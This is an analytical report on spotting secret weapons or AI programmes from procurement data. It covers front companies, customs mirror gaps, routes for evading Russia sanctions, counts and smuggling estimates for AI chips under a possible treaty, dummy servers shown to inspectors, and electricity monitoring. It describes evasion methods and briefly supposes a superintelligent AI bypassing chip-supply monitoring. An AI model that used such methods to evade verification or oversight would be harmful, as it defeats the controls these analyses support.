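Procurement evidence matters more now because inspectors see so little. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after military attacks on Iran began. In October 2026 its director general told the Security Council that Iran had still not let the agency verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. The war that began in February 2026 also makes purchases harder to interpret, since a country repairing bombed factories buys many of the things a secret plant would need.

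### How quickly the fronts come back

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how long Iran takes to replace a sanctioned front company. Registering a new one is quick, and in Hong Kong it can take less than a day. Opening a bank account and finding a supplier who will trust the new firm takes longer, perhaps weeks or months.

Suppose a front works for time T before a government lists it, and its replacement takes time R to start buying. The network then cannot buy for a fraction R / (T + R) of the time. If T is three years and R is one month, the loss is under 3 per cent. To stop the network for a quarter of the time, governments would have to list each front within three months of its opening. This assumes the network uses one front at a time. The 2006 vacuum pump enquiries came from two companies at once, so listing one might not have caused any gap.

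Press reports in 1993 linked the university to a secret centrifuge programme, and a German official said that year that his government would block anything destined for it. Albright and Brannan found that the research centre used the university's name less after that. But in 1996 the centre was still able to order a German gamma camera for 334,500 marks, this time with its own name on the bank credit.

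The number of designations is a poor guide to what Iran buys. For 29 September 2026, JNS reports ten, while *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement* (Shalal, 2026) reports 13 because it includes the State Department's listings as well as Treasury's. The ten are five people and five companies, and they form two buying networks plus a defence ministry representative in Beijing. Four of them are a Pakistani businessman and his companies in Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. If he had registered more branches, the count could have been higher with no change in what Iran bought.

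A count of listed companies measures how much effort a government is making and how many names banks have to screen, but not how many fronts are still unlisted. An analyst could in principle estimate the total number of fronts, listed and unlisted, from the overlap between two governments' lists. If one government lists 100 companies, another lists 60, and 30 are on both, the total would be about 100 × 60 / 30 = 200. This works only if the governments find companies independently. In practice they share intelligence, so the overlap is too large and the estimate too low.

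### Discovery or cost

Most of the enforcement described here concerned customers that governments already knew about. The United States had listed Shahid Bakeri in 2005 and HESA in 2008, and in 2026 it was still finding companies that bought for both. This is partly a selection effect, because investigators start with known customers and work outwards, and intelligence agencies may keep secret any new customers they discover.

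Analysts can still learn from purchases about a programme they already know exists. In early 2012 an Iranian firm tried to order 100,000 ring magnets from China, enough for up to 50,000 centrifuges, according to Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013). It is unclear whether the firm received them. Iran had installed only about 19,000 centrifuges by late 2013, so an analyst who based a forecast on the order would have greatly overestimated the number. Similar magnets are also used in ordinary products such as loudspeakers.

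Raising costs is closer to what governments say they want. Associated Press' *US targets Iran's military supply chain* (2026) lists disruption and higher costs for Iran's helpers among the aims of the September sanctions. A mark-up probably matters little to the programme. If middlemen charge the 25 per cent that Khan mentioned, they add $2.5 million to the price of $10 million of parts, and no government would give up a weapons programme to save that. Delays in getting goods that few firms make and the risk to middlemen are larger obstacles. Ghomi, for example, faces up to 20 years in prison if convicted.

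A hidden machine industry might have no listed customer for investigators to start from, and its buyers might break no law. Linking companies would still be useful, mainly for adding up orders. If 60 new robotics firms each ordered 10,000 speed reducers, no single order would look strange, but if several of the firms shared a bank account or phone number, that would be a reason to add their orders together.

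## Searching customs statistics for diverted goods

An investigator who has no suspect company to begin with can begin with the goods. Customs offices record nearly all legal trade across borders, and the published totals cover most countries over many years. A search for goods that went somewhere other than their declared destination has five steps:

1. Find the HS codes under which exporters would declare the good.
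2. Work out what trade under those codes normally looks like, country by country.
3. Compare the exporter's figures with the importer's.
4. Look for routes that appeared suddenly, for example after a ban.
5. Buy records of single shipments on the odd routes, to find out who sent and received the goods.

The first four steps need only free statistics and can identify at most a country and a type of good. The analyst needs the fifth step to get a company's name.

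### Turning a control list into customs codes

EU officials maintain a table that matches controlled goods with customs codes. In *Understanding nuclear trade*, Versino, Cojazzi and Contini use it to find the code for pressure transducers, instruments that turn pressure into an electrical signal. Centrifuge plants use them to measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride, but many chemical plants and chip factories also use them for their own gases. The code, 9026.20, covers every instrument for measuring the pressure of a liquid or gas, including cheap mechanical gauges.

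Price can narrow the search. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000, more than an ordinary gauge and less than the most sophisticated instruments. Versino and her co-authors took two years of monthly exports to an unnamed country and kept only the entries with an average price between $800 and $1,200. The few that remained were worth asking the exporting country about.

Filtering entries by average price works only when the monthly total includes few other goods. If an exporter sends ten controlled transducers at $1,000 each in the same month as 990 gauges at $20, the average price is about $30 and the filter discards the entry. Records of single shipments largely avoid this problem, because each has its own price.

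### Two estimates for each code

Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas*, asked which codes are worth watching at all. They split the question into two estimates and multiplied them:

P(nuclear | HS) = P(nuclear | listed) × P(listed | HS)

Trade control experts estimated P(listed | HS), the share of trade under an HS code that meets a specification on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. Nuclear experts estimated P(nuclear | listed), the chance that a good meeting the specification is for nuclear use. Both groups gave only orders of magnitude, and the atlas has ratings from "highest" to "low" instead of probabilities, so the probabilities in this table are made up to show how the method works.

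| Good and code | Trade that is the listed good | Listed good that is for nuclear use | Product | Atlas rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural uranium, 2844.10 | 95% | 95% | 90% | Highest |
| Beryllium, 8112.12 and two others | 30% | 30% | 9% | High |
| Nickel powder, 7504 | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | Low |
| Pressure instruments, 9026.20 | 1% | 5% | 0.05% | Not included |

Suppose the price filter keeps 80 per cent of the controlled transducers and 2 per cent of everything else. The listed good then makes up 29 per cent of the remaining trade, and the product in the last row rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 70.

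Most nuclear trade is legal, so a high product is not a sign of wrongdoing. The world exported more than $20 billion of natural uranium from 2016 to 2020, about two-fifths of it from Kazakhstan, which sells it openly.

The formula also leaves out unlisted goods that go to nuclear plants, such as a vacuum pump just under the size limit. In the example, 99 per cent of the trade under 9026.20 is unlisted. If one part in a thousand of that were for nuclear use, it would add 0.1 per cent, twice as much as the listed transducers. The atlas covers 17 goods, which do not include calcium metal or vacuum pumps, so an analyst who watched only those 17 would have missed both the Bitterfeld calcium and the pump enquiries of 2006.

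The atlas is most useful for the second step, finding what is normal. It has five years of imports and exports by country, with the main partners, and an index of how much a country trades in a good relative to its size. Suppose zirconium makes up $2 million of a country's $10 billion in imports, or 0.02 per cent. If zirconium is 0.005 per cent of world trade, the country imports four times its expected share. A country with a reactor programme might do so every year, but if the ratio rose from a half to four in one year, an analyst would want an explanation.

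### Calculating a mirror gap

Recorded import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. In *Mirror analysis as a support for risk management and valuation*, Grigoriou therefore expects the importer's figure to be about 1.06 times the exporter's.

Suppose Germany reports exporting 400 pumps worth $5 million to a country that reports importing 240 pumps worth $3.18 million from Germany. Freight would bring the value of all 400 pumps to $5.3 million, so the importing country's figures are missing $2.12 million, or 40 per cent of the value, and 40 per cent of the pumps. The price per pump matches once freight is included, which suggests that nobody understated the value. The other 160 pumps either never reached that country's customs or were recorded under another product code or country of origin. If the country had reported all 400 pumps at $3.18 million, the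 most likely explanation would be that an importer understated the price to save tax.

Innocent causes can produce gaps just as large:

- **Freight.** The 6 per cent is an average. Freight can add far more to the price of heavy, cheap goods.
- **Timing.** Goods that leave in December may arrive in January. In steady trade this nearly cancels out, but if trade doubles every year and the voyage takes six weeks, the importer's yearly total is always about 8 per cent too low.
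- **Re-exports.** An importer may record the country where the goods were made, while the exporter records the last destination it knew of. If a Dutch dealer sells a German pump to Kazakhstan, Kazakhstan may report an import from Germany that Germany recorded as an export to the Netherlands. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* calls the resulting inflation of port countries' figures the "Rotterdam effect".
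- **Classification.** Two customs officers may choose different codes for the same machine, which leaves a shortfall in one code and a surplus in its neighbour.
- **Missing reports.** Countries have different minimum values for reporting, and some send no data to the UN's Comtrade database. Grigoriou names Afghanistan, Cuba and Gabon.

Grigoriou measured the gaps for one country, which he keeps anonymous, using its 2016 customs declarations. By value, its recorded imports were only 74 per cent of what its partners reported exporting to it. By weight they were 101 per cent, so the goods had arrived and importers had probably understated their prices. When he compared total trade partner by partner, both sides had recorded a figure in 80 per cent of cases. For six-digit codes, that fell to 43 per cent. Another 35 per cent were imports that no partner had reported exporting, and 22 per cent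 were exports that the country had not recorded as imports.

A 40 per cent gap in one code is therefore unremarkable on its own. A change in the gap is better evidence, especially if it affects only one route. An analyst looking for such changes needs the raw Comtrade figures, because BACI, the data set behind the atlas, reconciles the importer's and exporter's reports and so removes the gap.

### China's missing imports

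Economists had mostly treated these gaps as measurement error until Fisman and Wei (2003) compared them with tax rates in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*. For 1,663 products, they compared Hong Kong's reported exports to China in 1998 with China's reported imports from Hong Kong. The gap was about 3 per cent wider for each additional percentage point of tax on a product. This suggests evasion, since clerical errors would not grow with the tax rate.

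Fisman and Wei also found that the gap was wider for goods that had similar, lower-taxed goods under the same four-digit heading. Once they allowed for this, they found no sign that importers were hiding total quantities, so the goods had mostly entered China under the wrong name. In 1996, tax rates on similar kinds of furniture differed by an average of 20 percentage points, and the gap was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed kinds. After China introduced uniform rates for furniture in 1997, that difference shrank to about 3 per cent.

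This is strong evidence of evasion across many products, but it cannot identify individual smuggled shipments. Even after Fisman and Wei averaged out much of the noise by grouping products with the same tax rate, tax explained only about a quarter of the variation in the gaps. A secret programme's purchases would have to stand out against the remaining variation.

Tax evasion also interferes with the search for goods used to make weapons. China's tariff on milling machines depended mainly on whether they were numerically controlled, which gave importers a reason to misdescribe the machines an arms analyst would count.

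### Goods lost on the way through Russia

Researchers can use the same method to look for sanctions evasion, with a ban in place of a tax. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned exports to Russia of some or all goods under 2,182 six-digit codes. Many other countries imposed similar bans, which gave economists a much larger test than any nuclear case.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) uses monthly export data from January 2017 to December 2023. EU and British exports to Russia fell by more than half, while exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic rose sharply from March 2022. These three countries are in a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross into Russia with few checks.

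To separate evasion from ordinary changes in trade, the study compared these countries with the rest of the world, the months before the ban with those after it, and banned goods with other goods. Suppose exports of banned goods to Kazakhstan rose by 80 per cent and exports of other goods there by 40 per cent, while exports to the rest of the world rose by 10 and 5 per cent. The gap is 40 points in Kazakhstan and 5 elsewhere, which leaves 35 points that neither Kazakh growth nor general demand for the banned goods explains. For the three countries together, the study found an excess of 20 to 45 per cent, depending on the type of good. There was no such difference before the war, and new routes appeared within two to four months of the sanctions.

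Many of the goods did not need to be re-exported. European lorries can reach Kazakhstan by driving through Russia, and a cargo with Kazakh papers can be left in Russia on the way. It then appears in the EU's export statistics but not in Kazakhstan's import statistics. Goods lost in this way made up around half of the abnormal exports to the three countries in 2022 and 2023, and these losses were 30 to 50 per cent greater for product groups under sanctions.

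After the EU banned the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023, losses of these goods fell somewhat more than losses of other goods. Rerouting was much weaker for products that sellers usually finance through banks, which suggests that banks were deterring some of it.

These routes replaced only about a tenth of the banned goods that the EU and Britain had stopped selling to Russia directly, although the share was high for hundreds of products. Some exporters may also have mislabelled goods, for example by declaring an industrial X-ray machine, which is under sanctions, as a dental one, which is not (Javorcik 2023). The evidence for mislabelling is weaker than the evidence for lost goods.

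Some of the new trade was legitimate. Western firms that lost their Russian customers looked for others, and Russian buyers turned to countries that had not imposed sanctions. Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner (2025), in *Dodging Trade Sanctions?*, tried to allow for this by comparing countries friendly to Russia with neutral ones. They looked at 44 customs codes for goods that Western governments had found in Russian weapons in Ukraine.

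After the invasion, the chance that a friendly country exported one of the 44 goods to Russia rose by 20 percentage points relative to a neutral country, compared with 12 points for all other goods. The Western allies also became about 4 points more likely to sell the 44 goods to the friendly countries, so exports became more likely on both legs of the route.

The 20 points are less conclusive than they look. The measure counts whether a country sold anything at all under a code in a year, so one box of capacitors counts as much as a thousand. The friendly group also includes China and Turkey, which can sell Russia goods they made themselves. Re-exports, meaning goods sold on without substantial change, are better evidence, but only Georgia, Moldova and Uzbekistan in the friendly group report them. Their chance of re-exporting the 44 goods to Russia rose by 13.5 points in 2022 but by only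 1.7 in 2023, which is within the margin of error. Enforcement may have worked in these three countries, or traders may have stopped declaring the goods as re-exports.

IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* describes findings that exports of some high-priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia increased in 2025.

### Estimating arms output from imports

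Analysts have also applied the Bitterfeld method to Russia, trying to judge from imports how fast its arms output is growing. The two goods they discuss most are nitrocellulose and machine tools.

Russia's imports of nitrocellulose, the main ingredient of gun propellant, roughly doubled between 2021 and 2023, according to press accounts of customs records. Suppose, for illustration, that they rose from 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes a year. A full charge for a 152 mm artillery shell takes about 8 kilograms of propellant, so the extra 1,500 tonnes would be enough for at most 190,000 charges. In 2024 Western officials thought Russia was making about three million shells a year, so the extra imports would supply propellant for about 6 per cent of them.

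The doubling of imports therefore does not mean that arms output doubled. What matters is

military supply = home production + imports − civilian use

and outsiders can see only the imports. If home production is 10,000 tonnes and civilian use 1,000, the military supply grows from 10,500 to 12,000 tonnes, or 14 per cent. If home production is only 3,000 tonnes, it grows by 43 per cent. Changes in stocks would widen the range further. The customs code, 3912.20, also covers the nitrocellulose in lacquers and printing inks. The propellant kind contains more nitrogen, but a six-digit code does not distinguish the two.

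A factory uses up nitrocellulose but keeps its machine tools for decades, so imports of machine tools, after allowing for replacements, show how fast capacity is growing. Suppose the arms industry has 50,000 machine tools and scraps 4 per cent of them a year. It needs 2,000 new ones a year to stay the same size. If it buys 3,000 it grows by 2 per cent, and if it buys 4,000 it grows by 4 per cent, so a rise of a third in purchases doubles the growth rate.

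Machine tools are a good early indicator of rising shell production because they arrive before the extra shells do. But an analyst has to add up imports from every supplier. Chupilkin and colleagues found that China's and Turkey's exports to Russia rose above their earlier trend from about the middle of 2022, and that the rise tended to be greater for banned goods. A large part of the rise may have replaced machines that Russia used to buy in Europe, so someone who looked only at Chinese exports could mistake a change of supplier for growth.

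### From statistics to single shipments

The last step is to search shipment records that name companies, like the Chilean ones for vacuum pumps. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and C4ADS, an American research group that held more than 800 million shipment records from ten data providers. The pilot tested whether such records could reveal previously unidentified front companies.

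Screening by control lists and customs codes was little help in finding new companies because the codes were too broad. Starting from known buyers worked better. For Pakistan, C4ADS took 55 entities that the American and Japanese governments had already linked to the nuclear programme. It found their foreign suppliers in 36,000 shipment records, then looked for the suppliers' other Pakistani customers. This produced 3,080 new entities of concern, too many to investigate individually, so the analysts ranked them by risk. The US Commerce Department later put at least six of the riskiest on its Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods.

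The group then tried machine learning on two different problems:

- **Misspelt names.** The first model, a random forest, combines the votes of many simple decision rules. It learned to recognise known companies from their addresses, goods and trading partners when a clerk had garbled the name. It found up to twice as many of their shipments as a name search did. In one batch of 6,179 new shipments it flagged 46, and after about an hour's checking the analysts rejected only two. The model was poor at finding new companies.
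- **Unknown companies.** The second model, an autoencoder, compresses each record into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild it. The engineers trained it on all shipments except those of companies with reported links to a weapons programme. It therefore rebuilt ordinary records well and unfamiliar ones badly, and the analysts examined the records with the largest errors.

The autoencoder processed 4.3 million rows and produced 50 leads. During the project, the Commerce Department added to its Entity List at least four of the companies the autoencoder had flagged. Another lead was a company half an hour's drive from an enrichment plant. The company did not appear online or in company registers, and it had imported lathes, ball bearings, heat exchangers and aluminium products. The search that started from known buyers had missed it because it had no recorded trade with any of them. The Commerce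 Department later acted against two of its foreign suppliers.

If all four companies were among the 50 leads, the hit rate was 8 per cent, which is impressive for a search through millions of rows. But the pilot could not measure how many secret buyers the model missed. A listing is also not fully independent confirmation, since officials may have had the same suspicions or known about C4ADS's research. The other 46 could be innocent firms with unusual orders or fronts that officials had not found. The training data also had a weakness, because the "ordinary" records still included any front company that nobody had suspected. If there were many of these, the model would have learned to treat their shipments as normal.

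### What customs records leave out

Two countries' trade figures can be compared only down to six-digit customs codes, because each country subdivides the codes further in its own way. An analyst using six-digit codes will therefore count some legal trade as banned. The EU's sanctions on Russia covered champagne but not prosecco, which has the same six-digit code. Luxury clothing was sanctioned only above a certain price, often 300 euros.

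Governments also withhold data, often for the goods analysts most want to see. In the EU and several other places, officials treat a figure as confidential if a reader could use it to work out what a single firm had sold. This is most likely for products with very few makers, and such products also make good indicators. A blank cell can mean that there was no trade, that the figure was withheld or that the country didn't report. *Do Sanctions Backfire?* (2026) counts a blank as zero trade only if the request to Comtrade succeeded and the country reported trade data for that year.

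A government can also stop publishing customs data, as Russia did with its detailed figures in 2022. Economists could follow the goods only because Russia's neighbours kept reporting. Arterburn and colleagues warn that other governments may restrict access to shipment records or change what they contain. Customs data also arrive late. Grigoriou writes that compiling a complete year of Comtrade data takes at least a year.

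Finally, goods that never cross a border leave no customs record, as with the South African piping for Libya. A machine industry could avoid customs records on a far larger scale if it grew inside a country that already makes most of the goods the industry needs. A hidden complex in China, for example, could buy speed reducers, machine-tool controls and rare-earth magnets from Chinese firms. Of the goods on the watch list, it might have to import only lithography machines and the most advanced chips, and chips can be smuggled in a suitcase.

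## Accounting for AI chips and electricity

Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an analyst can estimate how many exist, including smuggled chips that customs records miss. Subtracting the chips with known owners gives an upper limit on how many a hidden buyer could have. This wouldn't work for vacuum pumps, because too many companies make them.

Electricity is much harder to account for because nearly everyone buys it. But almost all factories need it, even those that make their own parts.

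### Counting from the factories outward

The American research organisation Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public count of AI chips. It converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit calculations the chip can do per second by the number Nvidia's H100 can do. Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so Epoch AI counts a million TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

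Chip companies rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the money spent on them. According to its *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, Epoch AI divides Nvidia's and AMD's reported revenue among their products and estimates an average price for each. Google designs its own chips, so Epoch AI estimates what Google pays Broadcom, its supplier. As a check, Epoch AI calculates how many wafers and how much advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory all these chips would have used, and compares the totals with world production. If the chips needed more memory than the three main makers produced, the count would be too high.

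The next step is to assign the chips to owners. Nvidia told investors that its five largest customers brought in slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the five using analysts' estimates and the companies' own investment spending. A share of revenue is not quite a share of chips, because big customers get a discount. If customers with a share h of the market pay a fraction d less than everyone else, they get

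(1 − hd) / (1 − d)

times as many chips per dollar as the average customer. With h at one half and d between 5 and 10 per cent, they get 3 to 6 per cent more chips.

Epoch used power capacity to estimate the number of AI chips at CoreWeave, a company that rents them out. In 2024 CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 MW of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip, including power for the rest of the server and the network. In 2025 it published only its power capacity, so Epoch converted megawatts to chips using similar watts-per-chip figures for newer models.

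Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch's data to ask how well governments could enforce a treaty limiting AI development. They write that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to a company. (They say "chips", but the figures are H100-equivalents.)

| Owner | Millions of H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- |
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | about 14.3 |
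| CoreWeave | 0.85 |
| xAI | 0.55 |
| Chinese companies, through legal channels | 1.12 |
| Everyone else | 3.36 |

The first row is the 15.7 million minus the next two rows. It is consistent with the figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that the five companies own over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The last row includes dozens of smaller cloud companies, research laboratories and firms that buy chips for their own use. Koopmanschap and Barten think analysts could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

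The limit is less certain than it sounds. A 5 per cent error in the holdings of the five largest owners would be about 700,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as large as the missing amount. Chips also take time to reach their users, since Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server assembler, and installation can take weeks or months more. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024. If the total stock grew at that rate and the average chip was installed a month after its sale, about 9 per cent of all the chips ever made, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents, would be sold but not yet installed at any time.

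The owner of a chip may also be known when its location is not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced only 15 per cent of the chips to specific buildings.

### How many chips reached China illegally

Smuggled chips are the best-studied part of the remainder. The United States has required licences for exporting advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and it tightened the rules a year later. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

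Epoch made this estimate in two ways. One starts from indictments and news investigations, which allege that about 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s, went missing or were diverted. Two cases make up nine-tenths of that total, one involving Super Micro servers and the other a Singapore cloud company called Megaspeed. Epoch then lowers the total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling.

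In a simplified version of the estimate, if three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, the total including the smaller cases would be about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate, which lowers the total to about 150,000.

| Share of smuggling that became public | Implied total |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.5 million |
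| 25% | 600,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the range comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the detection rate. Nobody has measured that rate for chips, and Epoch's central value of 25 per cent is partly based on how often authorities catch tax evasion and corporate fraud.

The other method starts from the number of dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and each might sell anywhere from a few hundred to more than ten thousand chips a year. If 75 dealers sold 1,600 chips each, the total for that year would be 120,000. Epoch assumes that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, which raises the total to nearly 150,000. For the whole period, this method gives an estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range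 of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch averaged the two results, which gave a combined lower limit of 290,000, higher than that of either method. That is justified only if the two methods' errors are independent, and they may not be, since several cases appear in both lists. Epoch also compares its figure with two others. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three figures are close, but their agreement is weak confirmation because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch borrowed its dealer method from CNAS.

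A case made public after Epoch's report suggests that Epoch was right to assume that a lot of smuggling goes undetected. According to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, prosecutors announced in October 2026 that they had charged Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company, with smuggling more than $300 million of Nvidia servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. At the $25,000 per chip implied by Epoch's other cases, that is about 12,000 chips. Epoch's list includes neither Lui nor his company, and only two of its cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, are larger.

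Far fewer smuggled chips appear in trade records. The research group C4ADS (2026) found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, which suggests perhaps 500 chips. Epoch's median estimate for 2024 and 2025 is 466,000 smuggled chips, so C4ADS found roughly one in a thousand. Its search counted only records that named the chip, and a careful smuggler would leave the name out.

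Epoch assumes that the largest owners received all the chips Nvidia attributed to them, so any smuggled chips must be among the 3.36 million in the last row of the ownership table. Smuggling at the median rate would account for a fifth of those chips, and possibly for much of the million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot explain.

Smuggled chips may also become harder to tell apart from legal imports inside China. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* reports that the American government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Some of these chips may not be delivered, but if most are, a Chinese data centre with restricted hardware could often have obtained it legally.

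### Dummy servers

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. The company is not a defendant. One of them, contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to smuggle goods and to obstruct justice. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* cites the indictment in describing him as a broker and "fixer".

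The servers allegedly went to a front company that ordered far more than it could store or use, and brokers took most of them on to China. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that were supposed to be in storage. According to the indictment, they had already gone to China, and Sun helped set out dummy servers in their place.

An inspector can't easily tell by looking at a server whether it contains working chips, but a dummy server draws no power. The claim that the servers were in storage avoided that check, since stored servers draw no power either. The claim was still suspicious, because chips lose value quickly and companies rarely leave them idle. Epoch makes the same assumption about CoreWeave, which would have tied up billions of dollars if it had bought chips a full quarter early.

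The check would have been simpler at Megaspeed. According to news reports that Epoch cites, the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia listed the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 were mostly recent models, which Epoch estimates need about 2,000 watts each, or about 100 MW in total. If Megaspeed had no building that could supply 100 MW, it would have to explain where those chips were.

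The US authorities were slow to act against Megaspeed. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited the company with Singaporean officers in June. The department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist only in November 2026. The announcement of the criminal investigation included no charges, and some or all of the missing chips may have an innocent explanation. CNAS (2025) attributes slow enforcement partly to an enforcement budget that had fallen in real terms while the agency's duties grew.

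New rules may provide better records. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If they do, an official could compare the two figures and look for sites that use too little electricity for their chips.

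### Could anyone build a secret chip factory?

Counting chips from the factories outward fails if there is a secret factory, or fab. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret fab for frontier AI chips is infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and does most of the advanced packaging, and the lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory come from the few firms on the watch list. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that an inspector would need to watch fewer than 20 fabs.

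Size is probably the weaker of the two reasons. About 60 H100-sized chips fit on one wafer. If half of them work, making a million chips a year takes about 33,000 wafers, or fewer than 3,000 a month. A large fab processes 100,000 a month, and one or two extreme-ultraviolet machines could probably keep up with 3,000. But even a small fab needs nearly every kind of tool that a large one has, along with very pure chemicals and engineers who have done the work before.

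Huawei's experience supports the argument from complexity. The company has Chinese state backing and does not need to hide its plans. Epoch AI nevertheless expects it to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Using only Chinese memory, its output might stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. A secret programme would face the same shortages and also have to hide its orders.

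Several things could change this. Koopmanschap and Barten mainly worry that a dangerous AI system will need less computing power over time, so a smaller fab with older technology would be enough. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold each year. The work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together, these trends would cut the power needed for a given job nearly fivefold a year, so a job that takes 100 MW now would take 10 MW in about 18 months.

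Koopmanschap and Barten think the data centre would still be harder to find than the fab, because a fab able to make enough chips would always be larger. They recommend tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips. Scher and Thiergart raise the more distant possibility that superintelligent AI could invent a way of making advanced chips without any of the existing suppliers, which would make a list of fabs useless.

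A machine industry might not need frontier chips for most of its work. A motor controller or a simple robot can run on much older types of chip, which many more factories make, and second-hand equipment for making them is on sale. A secret fab for these older chips is much easier to imagine, and Koopmanschap and Barten's argument does not rule it out.

### What electricity records show

Developers of large sites usually apply for a grid connection years before the site draws any power. The grid operator keeps the application, which lists the site's location and maximum load. The rating of the transformers limits how much power the site can draw. After the site opens, the meter records its electricity use in each half hour or quarter hour, which can give some indication of what is inside.

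A site that generates its own power avoids the grid's meter but needs fuel, unless it uses solar. A generator produces about 4 kWh per litre of diesel, so a steady 10 MW takes about 60,000 litres a day, or two road tankers. A coal plant with the same output burns about 100 tonnes a day. Gas is easier to hide from neighbours because it arrives by pipe, but the gas company meters it. Supplying 10 MW around the clock from solar would take about 50 MW of panels, a large bank of batteries and half a square kilometre or more of land.

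Many plants draw about 10 MW. Making a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that produces 10,000 tonnes a year uses

10,000 × 14 / 8,760 = 16 MW

on average, where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The table compares it with other loads. The steel figures are for 30,000 tonnes, the amount in the 100,000 robots a year of the hypothetical complex behind the watch list.

| Site | Average load | Pattern |
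| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10–15 MW | Nearly flat |
| Aluminium smelter, 10,000 tonnes a year | 16 MW | Nearly flat |
| 3,000 Bitcoin-mining machines | 10 MW | Nearly flat |
| Steel from scrap, 30,000 tonnes a year | 2 MW | Large swings with each batch |
| Steel from ore using hydrogen, 30,000 tonnes a year | 12 MW | Depends on how the hydrogen is made |

Koopmanschap and Barten give 10 MW for the AI site. CoreWeave's 1,472 watts per H100 gives nearly 15 MW before cooling.

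Electricity use alone could not distinguish the smelter from the AI site, because a smelter also draws power day and night to keep its cells hot. Deliveries could distinguish them, because the smelter needs about 19,000 tonnes of alumina a year, roughly two lorry loads a day, while a data centre receives very little once it is running.

The steel rows show how electricity data can complement purchase records. If the complex buys its steel, the supplier has a record of the sale. If it makes the steel from ore instead, there is no steel order, but its electricity use rises by about 12 MW. A machine industry that makes more of its own inputs therefore becomes harder to detect through purchases but easier to detect through energy use, until it also makes its own solar panels.

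### Doubts about power as a signal

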